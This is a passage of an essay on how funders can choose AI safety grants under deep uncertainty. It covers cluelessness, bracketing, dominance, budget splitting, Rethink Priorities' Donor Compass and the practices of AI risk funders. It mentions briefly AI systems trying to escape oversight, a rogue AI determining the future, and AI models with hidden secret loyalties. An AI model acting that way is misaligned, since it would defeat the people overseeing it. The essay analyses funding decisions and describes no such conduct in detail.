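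DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, which means getting safe and useful work from AI systems that might be trying to escape oversight. In one version, control work lowers the chance that a rogue AI determines the future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans do by 1 point. Most of the remaining probability goes to futures with a value of zero. If the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the humans' future 2, control work has an expected value of +0.0058. If the humans' future is worth only 0.2, the expected value is −0.0122. He thinks that both values are reasonable guesses and that any way of averaging them would be arbitrary.

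The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. A funder can accept the first two premises and still rank the research grant above doing nothing, because the grant's net change to the chance of survival stays between +1 and +2.5 in a million. That ranking fails only if the funder also believes that the grant's unknown effects could reduce the chance of survival by more than 1 in a million. For the hospital grant, unknown effects ten million times smaller would be enough, because the benefit to its thousand patients is worth as much as a one in ten trillion change in the chance of survival. So if we count all consequences, cluelessness undermines the case for ordinary charity more easily than the case for AI safety.

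DiGiovanni is least sure of the normative premise and the claim about best guesses. He expects criticism of these to be more productive, since disagreement about the empirical premise depends partly on intuitions that people find hard to explain.

### How unsure can a reasonable funder be?

The most direct reply is that the probability ranges are not that wide. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe what someone would have to believe for AI safety spending to do less good than bed nets. For example, they might believe that only 10¹⁴ people will ever live in the future, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that a billion dollars would remove only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think nobody could reasonably hold all of these beliefs, and that no reasonable set of probability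 assignments includes even one that gives such a low result.

They also deny that unawareness calls for a new kind of decision theory. A funder can add a *catch-all* outcome, "everything I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value. Learning what the catch-all contains might change the decision, but so might learning any other fact, and the funder can act rationally without knowing everything.

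This reply works better against doubts about the size of the benefit than against doubts about its direction. In Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic case, the spending still saves ten thousand lives per billion dollars, whereas DiGiovanni worries that it might lead to more deaths. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is a sensible judgement about a best estimate, but under imprecision the funder needs success to be more likely than backfiring on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. They concede that their claim about sets of assignments is less clear than the one about a single best estimate.

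They also give an example that poses a problem for their own position. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, with no idea that science would matter more. The catch-all would have included the scientific revolution, and it is hard to see what value that person could have assigned to it.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, argues that Greaves and MacAskill are overconfident. Even if human extinction would clearly be bad, it argues, the paths from our actions to extinction are so complex that trying to prevent it may make it more likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. AI safety work could also backfire in several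 ways.

### Extrapolating from known effects

We could instead treat the effects we know about as evidence about the rest. If most of a project's known effects are good, the unknown ones probably lean the same way. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* is somewhat sympathetic to this approach and says we can make reasonable guesses even about very remote consequences. DiGiovanni replied in the comments that the known effects are a tiny and biased sample.

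A large enough bias could reverse the apparent balance of considerations. Suppose people have found ten equally weighty considerations about the research grant, and seven favour it. If they were three times as likely to notice favourable considerations as unfavourable ones, the true ratio would be about seven in favour to nine against. Extrapolation therefore works if the funder can be confident that the bias is smaller than seven to three. The bias could also run the other way, since AI safety researchers like finding ingenious reasons why things go wrong. If people have searched hard for ways the grant could backfire and found few, that is some evidence that few exist.

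Another suggestion is that our judgements need only be slightly better than chance. Karnofsky, whom the list quotes, expects that as we learn more, the odds of doing good will look more like "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive number. A tiny ε is enough for a funder with precise probabilities. If the research grant has a 4 in a million chance of making a difference, and that difference is good with probability 50.0001%, the grant is worth 80,000 lives. But if ε could be slightly negative, the maximality rule gives no answer. DiGiovanni accepts that success at forecasting near-term events is weak evidence for our judgement about the far future, but sees no clear way to weigh it against the possible biases.

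Some critics would assume that the unknown effects cancel out, as they did in the example of helping an old lady across the road. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new effect should change our expectations about the undiscovered ones, which breaks the symmetry that cancelling requires. This reply alone doesn't refute the critics, because someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can reasonably give heads a probability of one half, even though the first toss will change that figure. But AI safety funders can't claim the same ignorance, because they already know many arguments for and against their projects. A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* called the broken symmetry "great news" because it means that we have some information, but that information helps only if we can tell whether it favors or counts against a project.

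### Does the argument rule out every choice?

If the argument is sound, nobody who considers all consequences has a reason to prefer funding a hospital to burning the money. Many people will take this as proof that one of the premises is false. The philosopher Richard Chappell, among others, argues that some actions are so obviously better than others that we should reject any theory that denies it. DiGiovanni replies that we cannot simply see which action has better total consequences, since that depends on adding up effects we mostly don't know. Chappell's argument is strong for comparisons like saving a child versus doing nothing, but it gives much less support to AI safety grants, because hardly anyone finds it obvious that a particular policy campaign will improve the far future.

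Greaves points out that complex cluelessness is common in everyday life. People choosing a degree, deciding whether to have children or wondering whether to give up caffeine also have conflicting reasons and no agreed way to weigh them. Most of them use their judgement and decide, and we would worry about someone who couldn't. She suggests that feeling paralysed about charity may therefore be a mistake as well, or that her three conditions do not capture what is really troubling about it.

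DiGiovanni answers that everyday judgements deserve more trust. We understand fairly well how a degree affects a career, and people have a record of making such choices successfully. Nobody understands how a grant affects civilisation after it has spread through space, or has a record of influencing it successfully. This explains why we can plan our own lives, but it does not make everyday choices any easier to compare by their total effect on the universe.

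He also denies that his conclusion means nothing matters. Honesty, compassion and loyalty can still guide us, and the maximality rule permits all the options it cannot rank. So people are still free to act, but the argument removes the reason most AI safety funders give for their choice, that their grants do more good overall than the alternatives.

### Is dominance easier to establish?

A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary suggested that funders could use stochastic dominance instead, because we can often tell that one option dominates another even when we can't calculate either expected value. DiGiovanni replied that dominance is at least as hard to establish when beliefs are severely imprecise.

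The grants support his claim. Suppose that survival is always good. If the campaign's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 30 in a million, it raises the chance of survival and dominates doing nothing. If the chance is above 30 in a million, doing nothing dominates the campaign. A funder whose range runs from 20 to 40 therefore can't use dominance to choose between them. The research grant does dominate doing nothing on every probability assignment, but it also has the higher expected value on every assignment, as a dominating option always does when expected values are finite. In that case, requiring dominance can only reduce the number of comparisons a funder can make.

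Dominance still helps if survival is always good but its expected value is infinite. It addresses uncertainty about how large the outcomes are, whereas DiGiovanni's argument is about whether a project makes good outcomes more likely at all.

### Bracketing

*Bracketing* means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with the two charities, where the bed nets are worth 10 to one child and a wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys nets. The wish has an expected value of 6, and the nets' expected value is between −60 and 15, so the maximality rule cannot rank them. If we set future generations aside, the nets are better because they are worth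 10 and the wish is worth 1.

In the simplest method, *bottom-up* bracketing, we set aside each person for whom we can't tell which option is better, and choose based on the rest. This can lead to bad choices. Suppose option A gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Cara, but we have no idea which. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cara gets nothing under A. We can't tell which option is better for Bob or for Cara, so we set them both aside and choose A for Ann's sake, even though B is certain to produce a total of 20 and A only 11.

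Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down* bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here it is clear for all three people together, so we choose B. If the largest such group is everyone except future generations, we choose the option that is better for that group.

We can apply this to the three grants by treating the hospital's patients as one beneficiary and the future that follows survival as another. In the table's second row, the research grant's largest possible chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 2 to 4 in a million. In the third row, the hospital grant might also raise or lower the chance of survival by more than one in ten trillion.

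| What the funder is clueless about | Options the maximality rule permits | Grant that bracketing ranks below no other |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign's effect on survival | Research, campaign | Research |
| Both AI grants' effects on survival | Hospital, research, campaign | Hospital |
| All three grants' effects on survival | Any grant, or doing nothing | Hospital |

The last row applies to anyone who accepts the unawareness argument. The maximality rule then permits every option, while bracketing selects the hospital because of its thousand patients. Kollin and colleagues think this situation is usual, and conclude that bracketing favours projects with near-term benefits.

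Bracketing can rank options in a circle. Suppose the campaign would also save ten patients for certain, and the funder is clueless only about its effect on survival. Bracketing ranks the campaign above the research grant, because their effects on survival cannot be compared and the campaign saves ten patients. It ranks the hospital above the campaign for the same reason, since the hospital saves 1,000 patients and the campaign saves 10. But it ranks research above the hospital, because that comparison is clear when we include everyone. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing is about what to choose, not which outcomes are better, so the rankings need not form a single order. To stop anyone exploiting the circle through a series of swaps, they first exclude plans that involve a clearly worse choice at some stage, then apply bracketing to the rest.

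Brian Hedden raises a deeper objection to this kind of reasoning. If we can't tell which option is better for someone, the reasons concerning that person do not balance exactly, so a small benefit to somebody else need not determine which option we should choose. Kollin and colleagues say that this argument assumes its conclusion. That may be so, but their own case for bracketing is mainly that it gives intuitive answers in cases like that of the bed nets. Its answer may seem less intuitive to a funder who must ignore an effect of up to 10¹¹ lives in order to save ten patients.

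Bracketing does not always count against AI safety either. Suppose the funder keeps the original ranges but can't say whether the far future will be good or bad. Setting the far future aside still leaves the eight billion people alive today, whom a catastrophe would kill. The research grant is worth between 8,000 and 20,000 of their lives, so it beats the hospital. Real AI projects may not do as well. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, expects that without the far future it would be hard to show that AI risk work is more cost-effective than the best animal welfare projects. The commenter also warns that unawareness can apply to near-term effects. If a funder understands too little about how AI research affects people alive today, bracketing sets those effects aside too, and the hospital grant ranks first again.

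## Dividing a budget among projects

Most funders can pay for more than one project, so they don't have to back only the top-ranked grant. Splitting the money is especially tempting for someone who can't decide which rule to follow. The rules give different results for the three grants, and nearly every result depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

| Rule | Grant ranked first | What the verdict depends on |
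|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Campaign | Survival has a finite, positive average value, and the campaign's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 28 in a million |
| Relative invariant value | Campaign if the future leans good, hospital if it leans bad | The balance of good and bad among the most extreme futures |
| Stochastic dominance | Campaign | Survival is never bad, and the background is uncertain by at least about a billion lives |
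| Bounded utility | Hospital if K is below 33 million lives, otherwise campaign | The choice of K, and whether lives nobody can affect count |
| Rounding down | Campaign at a threshold of 1 in 100,000, hospital at 1 in 10,000 | The threshold, and whether it applies to the difference made or to final outcomes |
| Extra weight on harm | Research at weights between 1.04 and 3 | The weight |
| Maximality | None (research and campaign both permitted) | The range of probabilities the evidence allows |
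| Bracketing | Research or hospital | Whether the funder is clueless about the campaign alone or about both AI grants |

### Splitting under a single rule

A funder who maximizes expected value puts each dollar where it does the most good, so all the money goes to one project unless returns diminish. Suppose each grant in the example costs $1 million, and the net change in the chance of survival grows with the square root of spending, so four times the money has twice the effect. With $13 million, the best split is $9 million for the campaign and $4 million for research. This split raises the chance of survival by 13 in a million, compared with 10.8 in a million if the campaign gets everything.

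The hospital still gets nothing, because at that point another million dollars is worth about five billion lives at either AI project and 1,000 at the hospital. Spending on AI would have to grow 25 trillion times larger before a dollar did as much good at the hospital. With stakes this high, diminishing returns can justify dividing money among AI projects, but not giving some of it to hospitals.

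The square-root assumption also obscures a danger because it shrinks benefits and harms together. If the campaign's chance of averting a catastrophe grows with the square root of spending, but its chance of causing one grows in direct proportion to spending, the best budget is about $310,000. That raises the chance of survival by 8.3 in a million, nearly three times as much as the full $1 million campaign. A campaign costing more than about $1.23 million does more harm than good.

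Risk aversion can also favour splitting, if projects succeed or fail independently. A funder who weighs harm twice as heavily as benefit would reject any single project with the 51/49 odds that Wiblin and Karnofsky discussed. But the same funder would accept spreading the money evenly over 200 such projects, because the good and bad results would offset each other enough to make the package worth funding.

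That reasoning doesn't apply to the research and campaign grants. Each is so unlikely to make any difference that both will almost never matter at once, so a gain from one will rarely offset harm from the other. Dividing the money between them only gives odds of harm between those of the two grants. A funder who counts harm double should give everything to research, at least until its returns diminish.

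### Splitting between rules

Someone who finds several decision rules plausible needs a way to combine them. Rethink Priorities built a Portfolio Builder that uses a decision rule and a set of cost curves to evaluate ways of dividing money among global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its *Moral Parliament Tool* adds uncertainty between worldviews, each of which combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* describes an update that year covering comparisons between health charities, animal species and movement-building strategies, but its list of uses includes no AI projects.

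In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a successor that includes AI, the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. One of these is the Frontier AI Fund, which raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Donors can run the underlying model with their own assumptions on a website called Donor Compass.

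The model starts from simulations of how much good each fund does per dollar. The user describes one or more worldviews and gives each a *credence*, or degree of belief. For each worldview, the model then reduces a fund's simulated results to a single score, using that worldview's moral weights, discounts for the distant future and attitude to risk. The model allocates the budget in small increments and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives money.

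Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples using data from March 2026. Both columns of the table show scores for a worldview that values only humans, including future generations. The second column discounts the most optimistic simulations, giving rapidly falling weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and almost none to those above the 99th.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes |
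|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's loss in the second column is about 25 times its gain in the first. The two scores imply that the best few per cent of outcomes add about 2.8 × 10³¹ to the fund's average, and all the others subtract about 2.7 × 10³¹. The AI fund resembles the campaign grant in this respect. The sceptical attitude is lopsided because it discounts the best outcomes but counts the worst in full. A lopsided cut also reversed the sign of both AI grants under Wilkinson's rule.

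Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% credence in the sceptical view and 20% in the risk-neutral view. If the donor divides the money in those proportions and spends each share according to that view, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the model instead averages the two views' scores, weighted by credence, biosecurity gets all $10 million. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the enormous size of the risk-neutral scores, but the sceptical view's scores for the catastrophe funds are also enormous. If the donor's credence in risk neutrality fell below about 4.4%, the averages for biosecurity and nuclear work would turn negative and GiveWell would get everything. The AI fund's average is positive only if that credence is above 96%.

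The AI fund gets no money in any of the published examples, but this is weak evidence about AI safety because the inputs are so uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, biological and nuclear causes, and that small changes in those shares can shift much of the budget. The model also treats all diminishing returns alike, whether extra money makes success less likely or makes a project more likely to backfire, so it could fail to identify a campaign that has grown too large.

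In the current version, a worldview can include a cluelessness factor for each future period. A factor of zero leaves the period out, which is close to bracketing. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* cites cluelessness, risk aversion and the speculative nature of many AI projects as reasons AI doesn't get the whole budget. The Cross-Cause Fund's own split combines many worldviews and several methods of aggregation. The fund has paid out little so far, just over $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

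Giving each view its own share of the money can work badly when the project that ranks highest on one view is harmful on another. Suppose a funder has $2 million and gives equal weight to expected value and a rule that counts harm double. Equal shares would pay for one campaign grant and one research grant. Together, these change the chance of survival by +5 in a million on the expected value view but score −23 on the harm-averse view, where the campaign scores −24 and research +1. If the whole $2 million went to research and its effects doubled, the result would be +4 on the expected value view and +2 on the harm-averse view. Two people holding these views would surely make that deal. Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods, which are designed to find compromises of this kind.

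### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Whichever rule a funder follows, the project with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, since a project can top the list because it is good or because the errors in its estimate happen to favor it. Suppose the net changes that 100 projects make to the chance of survival follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 millionth and a standard deviation of 1 millionth, and that the estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will average about 4.5 millionths, but the true value of that project will average only about 2.8 millionths.

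The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the funder would have expected without it:

corrected value = m + (estimate − m) × t² / (t² + s²)

Here m and t are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and s is the typical error in the estimate. In the example, s equals t, so we move every estimate halfway to the mean, which turns 4.5 into about 2.8.

Shrinking reverses the ranking of the two AI grants if the funder's estimates of their chances of averting and causing a catastrophe each have a typical error of 10%. For the research grant, those errors combine to only about 0.3 in a million, so its estimated net change falls only from 2 to 1.9 in a million. For the campaign, they combine to about 4 in a million, which exceeds its estimated net change of 3 in a million, and shrinking reduces that estimate to 1.1. The campaign still ranks higher only if the typical error is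 below about 2.5%. These figures depend on the assumed mean and spread of the true values, but any reasonable choice would shrink the campaign's estimate more because it is much noisier.

This correction relies on the bell curve, which makes extremely good projects so rare that a spectacular estimate is almost certainly a mistake. It works less well with heavier tails. Suppose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and two projects appear to save 10,000 and 1,000,000 lives. If the true values follow a log-normal curve with a median of one life and an equally wide spread, the corrected averages are about 380 and 3,800. If they follow a power law with a tail index of 1/2, the corrected averages equal the original estimates, because huge successes are common enough to make up for the inflated estimates.

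We would divide both estimates by about 14 if the tail index were 1, and by about 2,800 if it were 2. Ord's health data were not enough to determine the shape of the tail, and funders have even less data on AI projects. Under a power law, we also divide all equally uncertain estimates by the same factor, so the correction never changes their ranking, and the funder may still not know how much to trust it.

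### What AI risk funders do

Funders of AI risk work admit that some of their grants may do harm. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who pays for safety work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has said that uncertainty about whether projects help or hurt comes up repeatedly in the fund's grant debates. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told donors that nobody could honestly say a donation to it was definitely good on balance. The manager doubted that any action aimed at the long-run future has much more than a 60 or 70% chance of turning out well. The campaign's 53% is unimpressive but not unusual by that standard, and the research grant's 75% looks optimistic. The manager also admitted that the fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants, so its experience is weak evidence of how common they are.

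The Long-Term Future Fund dealt with the problem partly by holding projects that involved contact with policymakers to a higher standard than policy research. Its managers worried that a clumsy project could make an issue partisan, put officials off the subject or discourage better people from trying. A critic with policy experience thought they overrated these dangers, because many people must agree to a bad proposal before it becomes law. The critic also complained that grantmakers almost never assess the risk that someone worse will do the work if they reject a project. This complaint is fair, and it applies to any funder who treats rejecting a proposal as the safe choice.

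Before comparing proposals, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out those with a high enough probability of serious harm, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. It worries most about work that speeds up AI or makes dangerous systems look safe. Fund managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves those whose average exceeds a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The scale works like a bounded utility function, because even a manager who expects a catastrophe can't go below −5. If five managers gave +5 and that one gave −5, the average would be 3.3 and the grant would pass, so the fund has to catch such grants during screening.

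Coefficient Giving divides its budget among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one. Its *Worldview Diversification* defends this by arguing that moral frameworks may have no common scale, and accepts that the result won't maximize impact by any single standard. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that if the division is meant to approximate expected value, a funder would do better to estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and move money until the last dollar spent in each area does the same amount of good.

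In practice, Coefficient Giving does some of both. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how it tries to equalize returns within cause areas and sometimes across them. Neither approach settles whether a particular AI project helps or harms, so the group spreads its AI money over work that seems good in many different futures, without relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. This protects it against being wrong about one strategy, but not against a mistake that all the strategies share.

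These decisions now involve much larger sums. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, across more than 200 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, after making over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, most of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, which expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

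EA Funds has launched a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. Like venture capitalists, it takes a hits-based approach. But as the ARM Fund points out, venture capitalists usually lose no more than they invest, while a bad AI grant can do harm. EA Funds expects far more money to reach the field over the next few years and thinks good organizations will be scarcer than money. If so, funders will feel pressure to expand the projects they already fund, which is dangerous when harms grow faster than benefits.

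### Changing the projects

A funder can often do more good by asking for a better version of a project than by choosing a better rule. The table compares the original campaign with three revisions and gives all chances per million.

| Version of the campaign | Chance of averting | Chance of causing | Net change | Weight on harm at which it is no better than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 27 | +3 | 1.11 |
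| Harmful part removed | 20 | 9 | +11 | 2.2 |
| Staged, with a right to stop | 29 | 0 | +29 | None |
| Paired with a second project | 31 | 9 | +22 | 3.4 |

All three versions have a higher expected value than the original, and all three dominate it if survival is always good. Under bounded utility, the staged campaign beats the hospital grant for any K above about 3.4 million lives, while the original does so only above 33 million. But at a rounding threshold of 1 in 10,000, every version is still worth nothing. If the future tends to be bad, relative invariant value ranks the three versions below the original, because they save humanity more often. A funder who expects such a future should look for ways to improve it instead of ways to make survival more likely.

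Removing a harmful part can improve a project. Suppose most of the danger comes from advertisements that attack one political party, and dropping them removes two-thirds of the harm but also a third of the benefit. This helps under expected value, and it helps even more if harm counts extra. It can also satisfy the maximality rule. If the original chance of causing a catastrophe was between 20 and 40 in a million, the new one is between about 7 and 13, and the campaign is now better than both doing nothing and the research grant on every probability assignment. AISI made this kind of change when it tightened its internet controls after its testing incident.

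The second revision stages the grant. It uses the earlier story in which the campaign is dangerous only if there is a political backlash. The funder pays for a first stage and stops if the backlash comes. Expected value and extra weight on harm both strongly favour this, but rounding down at 28 in a million still counts against it.

The Long-Term Future Fund used a form of staging, backing risky projects once and setting a higher bar for renewal. Staging works only if signs of harm appear before the harm is done. Years after the work on RLHF was finished, people were still arguing about whether it had done harm. Staging also requires that the project can be stopped, and a new organization may find other donors to keep it going.

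A funder can spend part of the budget on finding out whether a project does more good than harm. Suppose the campaign's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 20 or 34 in a million, which averages 27, and a study could find out which. If it is 20, the funder backs the campaign, for a net gain of 10 in a million. If it is 34, the funder backs research, for a gain of 2. The average gain is 6, twice the 3 that the campaign offers without the study. If the grants' effects are proportional to spending, the study is worth up to half the budget. A study that gave the right answer only three-quarters of the time would be worth up to about 29%.

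A funder who weighs harm at more than about 1.4 times benefit gains nothing from this study, because research beats the campaign whatever the result. Under maximality, evidence helps if some possible result would bring all the probability assignments into agreement. That may be realistic for a question like whether a campaign will antagonize one party, but it is much less realistic for DiGiovanni's worry about effects nobody has thought of, because no one can commission a study of them.

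*Pairing projects.* Rethink Priorities notes that an investment too risky to make alone may be acceptable as part of a package. Suppose the campaign seeks strict limits on who can build advanced AI, and most of its harm comes from the chance that one of the remaining developers seizes power. A second project looks for secret loyalties in AI models. It cuts the campaign's chance of causing a catastrophe from 27 in a million to 7 in a million and lowers the chance of catastrophe from other causes by 1 in a million, but adds a 2 in a million chance of causing one through false reassurance. The second project alone would do slightly more harm than good, but the two together raise the chance of survival by 22 in a million.

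A funder can see this only by evaluating the two projects together. If two funders each counted harm double and judged the projects separately, they would score the campaign at −24 and the second project at −3 and turn both down, even though the pair scores +13. The Cross-Cause Fund's model could easily miss such a pair too, because it scores each fund separately and, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, has trouble capturing how grants affect one another.
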